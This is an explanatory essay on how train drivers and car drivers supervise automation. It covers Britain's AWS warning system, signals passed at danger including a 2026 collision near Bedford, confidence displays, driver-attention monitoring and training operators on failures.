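Britain's Automatic Warning System (AWS), which staff had isolated on the express that crashed at Southall, combines an alarm with an automatic brake that the driver can cancel. Magnets between the rails, usually about 180 metres before a signal, trigger a bell or chime in the cab if the signal is green and a horn if it is not. The emergency brake comes on unless the driver acknowledges the horn by pressing a button within a short time, according to The Straits Times' *Driver killed in UK train collision passed red signal, say investigators*.

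The design is fail-safe if it loses power. A permanent magnet triggers the warning horn, and an electromagnet cancels it only when the signal is green, so without power the horn sounds even at a green signal.

Pressing the button cancels the brake and displays a yellow-and-black disc as a reminder. After that, AWS does not check whether the driver slows down. A prompt press is good evidence that he is awake, but not that he has read the signal. AWS therefore protects passengers better when the driver has collapsed than when he wrongly believes that the signal is about to clear.

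The horn is also the same for a caution signal and a red one. A driver following another train closely may hear it at signal after signal. The warnings are correct but mostly redundant, because he has nearly always seen the signal already and begun to slow. Suppose that a driver acknowledges 50 horns a shift for 200 shifts a year, and that without the horn he would miss one signal in 5,000. He then needs the horn twice a year, and the other 9,998 times he practises pressing a button without needing to think about it.

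Investigators have found signs of this habit, though rarely on its own. A driver passed a red signal at Didcot in August 2007 after failing to respond to the caution signal before it. RAIB (2008) thought several factors had probably combined. He had expected the caution signal to clear, formed a mistaken picture of the situation and lost focus on driving. He had also cancelled two AWS warnings in quick succession without checking the signal.

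Distraction played a larger part in March 2015, when a steam-hauled excursion train passed a red signal at Wootton Bassett. RAIB found that activity in the cab had distracted the driver, so he missed the caution signal, and that he may have misunderstood an AWS warning. The crew had also used an isolating valve to stop the system from braking the train after an earlier warning, which disabled the protection that should have braked it at the red signal. Overriding the brake was a much clearer fault than acknowledging a warning too readily. A court later fined the train company £200,000 and gave the driver a suspended prison sentence.

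McLeod, Walker and Moray (2005) analysed how drivers used AWS and argued that researchers could understand a driver's performance only by considering what he was thinking and expecting at that time and place. This fits the Didcot findings. Accident reports can show that habit contributed to a particular mistake, but they are poor evidence that AWS does more harm than good, because they leave out all the occasions when the horn brought a driver's attention back in time.

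Courts have had to decide how much weight to give a driver's acknowledgement of a warning. In March 1989 a train driver passed a red signal at Purley, south of London, and hit another train, killing five people. He had apparently cancelled the warnings at the signals before it. He pleaded guilty to manslaughter and went to prison. In 2007 the Court of Appeal quashed his conviction after hearing that drivers had passed the same signal at red four times in the five years before the crash. Repeated mistakes by different drivers at one signal suggest that something there was misleading them, and the railway was better placed than any of them to notice.

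Britain has since fitted many signals with the Train Protection and Warning System. It brakes a train that passes a red signal or approaches one too fast, even if the driver has acknowledged the AWS horn. Drivers still have to read the signals, but the railway no longer relies on a button press as evidence that they have read them.

### The collision near Bedford

At about 5.13 p.m. on 19 June 2026, a train from Corby to London ran into the back of a stationary train from Nottingham near Elstow, about two and a half miles south of Bedford. The driver of the Corby train died, and more than 160 of the estimated 257 people on the two trains were injured.

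Black Cat Radio's *RAIB issues interim report into the train crash near Elstow* (2026) sets out RAIB's main findings of 1 October. The Nottingham train had stopped unexpectedly after its emergency brakes applied automatically, and the signal behind it was correctly showing red. The Corby train passed that signal at about 58 mph and was still accelerating. Its driver first braked at about 76 mph, about ten seconds before the collision, and the train hit at about 50 mph. If it slowed at a steady rate, it covered about 280 metres while braking and would have needed about 500 metres to stop.

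Turner (2026) reports in *RAIB says East Midlands train hit 76mph after Bedford Train Crash warning* that the Corby train's driver acknowledged an automatic AWS warning. Turner also reports that the train in front had stopped after a false AWS warning at a green signal, and that another train of the same class received a false warning at that signal in the following weeks. Black Cat Radio's account includes none of these details, so they need some caution. Turner also puts the driver's warning after the red signal, although AWS normally sounds before one.

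RAIB has not established why the train passed the red signal. Even if the driver pressed the button to acknowledge the warning, he may not have done so out of habit. RAIB planned to examine the signal's position and visibility, according to CNA's *Driver killed in UK train collision passed red signal*, and Turner reports that it is also investigating whether the warning system worked as intended. The rail regulator, ORR (2026), is conducting a separate investigation under health and safety law. Mondaq's *RAIB Interim Report Identifies Early Factors In Bedford Rail Crash* (2026) quotes a lawyer as saying human error was "likely a factor", but she represents an injured passenger, and RAIB does not decide blame.

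If Turner's account of the front train is right, a false alarm left a passenger train standing on a main line. A red signal was protecting it, so the false alarm does not explain why the second train failed to stop, but it does show that a needless stop can have worse consequences than a delay.

### Displays of state and confidence

A driver who hears the AWS horn learns only that the signal is not green. A display can show an operator more, such as what the automation has detected, what it is about to do and its confidence level. The operator can then watch more closely when confidence is low, instead of trying to watch equally closely all the time.

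McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested a display of an aid's confidence with 30 pilots in a simulator. The aid helped them deal with ice on the aircraft but was sometimes wrong. Some pilots knew only how accurate it was overall, while others could see its confidence change during the flight. Those who could see these changes had fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse a response that was not working.

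Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013) ran a similar study with 59 drivers in a simulated automated car in snow. Drivers who saw a display of the car's uncertainty took over faster when needed. They trusted the car less than the other drivers did, which was appropriate in the conditions, but they also spent less time looking at the road. That is fine if the display is right, but if it shows high confidence during a failure, those drivers are worse placed to respond than people who had never relied on it.

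Such displays therefore help most with failures that lower the system's confidence. Heavy snow lowers a camera's confidence, and the driver can see the drop on the display. But if the system mistakes a white lorry for open sky, the display may still show high confidence that the road is clear. A maker should test how often its system is wrong at high confidence before expecting drivers to rely on the display.

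Extra information can also clutter a display. Wang and colleagues showed drivers what the car had detected and where it planned to go, but left out numerical confidence scores because they thought these would demand too much attention.

The most useful information may be about the vehicle's performance rather than confidence. At Shady Grove in 1996, a display comparing the train's actual braking with the rate the signal designers had assumed would have shown, at the previous stations, both the operator and the control centre that something was wrong.

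### Checking that the operator is watching

Cars with partial automation usually monitor drivers through sensors in the steering wheel, a camera facing the driver, or both. If the driver seems inattentive, the car gives a visual reminder, then louder warnings, and may finally slow down or lock him out of the feature. Steering sensors are cheaper but detect only force or touch. A camera can detect where the driver is looking, though not whether he has understood what he sees.

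A field study reported in 2024 by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, shows how drivers adapt to attention warnings. Fourteen people drove a Tesla for a month, covering more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. They set off 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. In about half of these, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not moving it enough for the sensor to detect. Most drivers ended the warning within about three seconds, and warnings escalated 64 per cent less often after the first week.

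This result may mean that drivers became more attentive, or that they learned to pass the car's checks while doing something else. The institute favoured the second explanation, and a sensor in the steering wheel probably could not distinguish between them. Pressing the AWS button has the same weakness, because it shows that the operator has responded but not what he has noticed.

For *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) interviewed 103 Tesla users. Some said that the car had switched the automation off because it wrongly classified them as inattentive while they were supervising it. The paper also cites earlier findings that some drivers manipulate the steering wheel to fake attention. Interviews cannot show how common either problem is, especially as the researchers recruited through online communities and 91 per cent of participants were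 men. But if a system interrupts attentive drivers and also fails to detect inattentive ones, both groups have a reason to cheat it.

American regulators have pressed carmakers to monitor drivers better. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's checks on drivers. Four months later, after cars with the update had crashed, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. In March 2024, the insurance institute rated the safeguards on 14 partial-automation systems. It rated 11 poor, one acceptable and none good, its top rating.

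Employers can do more with the results of driver monitoring than carmakers can. Fitzharris, Liu and colleagues (2017) studied truck drivers whose cabs had cameras that detected signs of fatigue. Compared with a period without warnings, detected fatigue events fell by about 66 per cent when the cab sounded a warning, and by about 94 per cent when the employer also received the information and followed it up. The trucks had no automated steering, so the study provides little evidence about complacency. It suggests that a warning works better when someone can change a driver's shifts or send the driver home to sleep.

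Monitoring of this kind reduces drivers' privacy, and they may reasonably fear that their employer will use the recordings mainly to discipline them. The records can also be used against whoever keeps them. In the Benavides case, the plaintiffs used Tesla's logs of George McGee's repeated lockouts to argue that the company had known he was misusing Autopilot. An employer that records an operator's inattention for months and does nothing would find it hard to claim that it could not have foreseen his last lapse.

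### Practice and training with failures

An attentive operator still needs to know what a failure looks like. *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) tested whether experiencing failures in training makes people check automated aids more. In the study, 24 engineering students trained to run a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. All learned that the aid could be wrong, but only half experienced wrong diagnoses during training.

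Later, the students who had experienced failures checked significantly more of the evidence before accepting a diagnosis, but still less than they should have. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, five of the 24 students followed it, and those five had generally checked less than the others. The experiment was too small to show whether the training would prevent such mistakes, but it does show that people check more after seeing a system fail than after only being told that it can.

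The lesson may also be narrow. In a second experiment published that year, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey found that people who had seen an aid miss faults became better at watching for missed faults, but did not check its diagnoses more carefully. An employer therefore has to choose which failures to include in training, and will tend to pick those it has already thought of.

Operators who always train on the same failures can do well in tests and still be unprepared for a surprise. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested 18 airline pilots in a simulator on emergencies such as stalls and engine failures. The pilots responded well when the emergencies came in the form they had practised for tests, but more slowly and much less consistently when the same emergencies came unexpectedly. Passing an annual test is therefore weak evidence that an operator could have handled the unexpected failure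 that caused a fatal accident.

Practice at manual control addresses a different problem, the loss of skill. In 1995 the Washington Metro's managers ended their operators' weekly practice, although the operators still needed to be able to drive by hand. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots to study what pilots lose by relying on automation. The pilots flew by hand fairly well, if a little rustily, but had more trouble with the thinking that goes with manual flying, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next step and recognising instrument failures. A few minutes of steering in each shift may therefore leave the more important thinking skills unpractised.

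American airlines have to provide some of this training. Since 2019, their pilots have had to practise full stalls, manual arrivals and departures, and flying with unreliable airspeed readings. The airspeed exercise is the most relevant to silent failures, because the pilot has to decide which instruments to believe.

Simulators are expensive, and practising on a vehicle with passengers is risky. Hand driving on the Metro had caused accidents, and an operator who practises only on dry rails learns little about slippery ones. An employer can reasonably decide that some failures are too rare to train for, but its safety calculations should then not assume that the operator will catch them.
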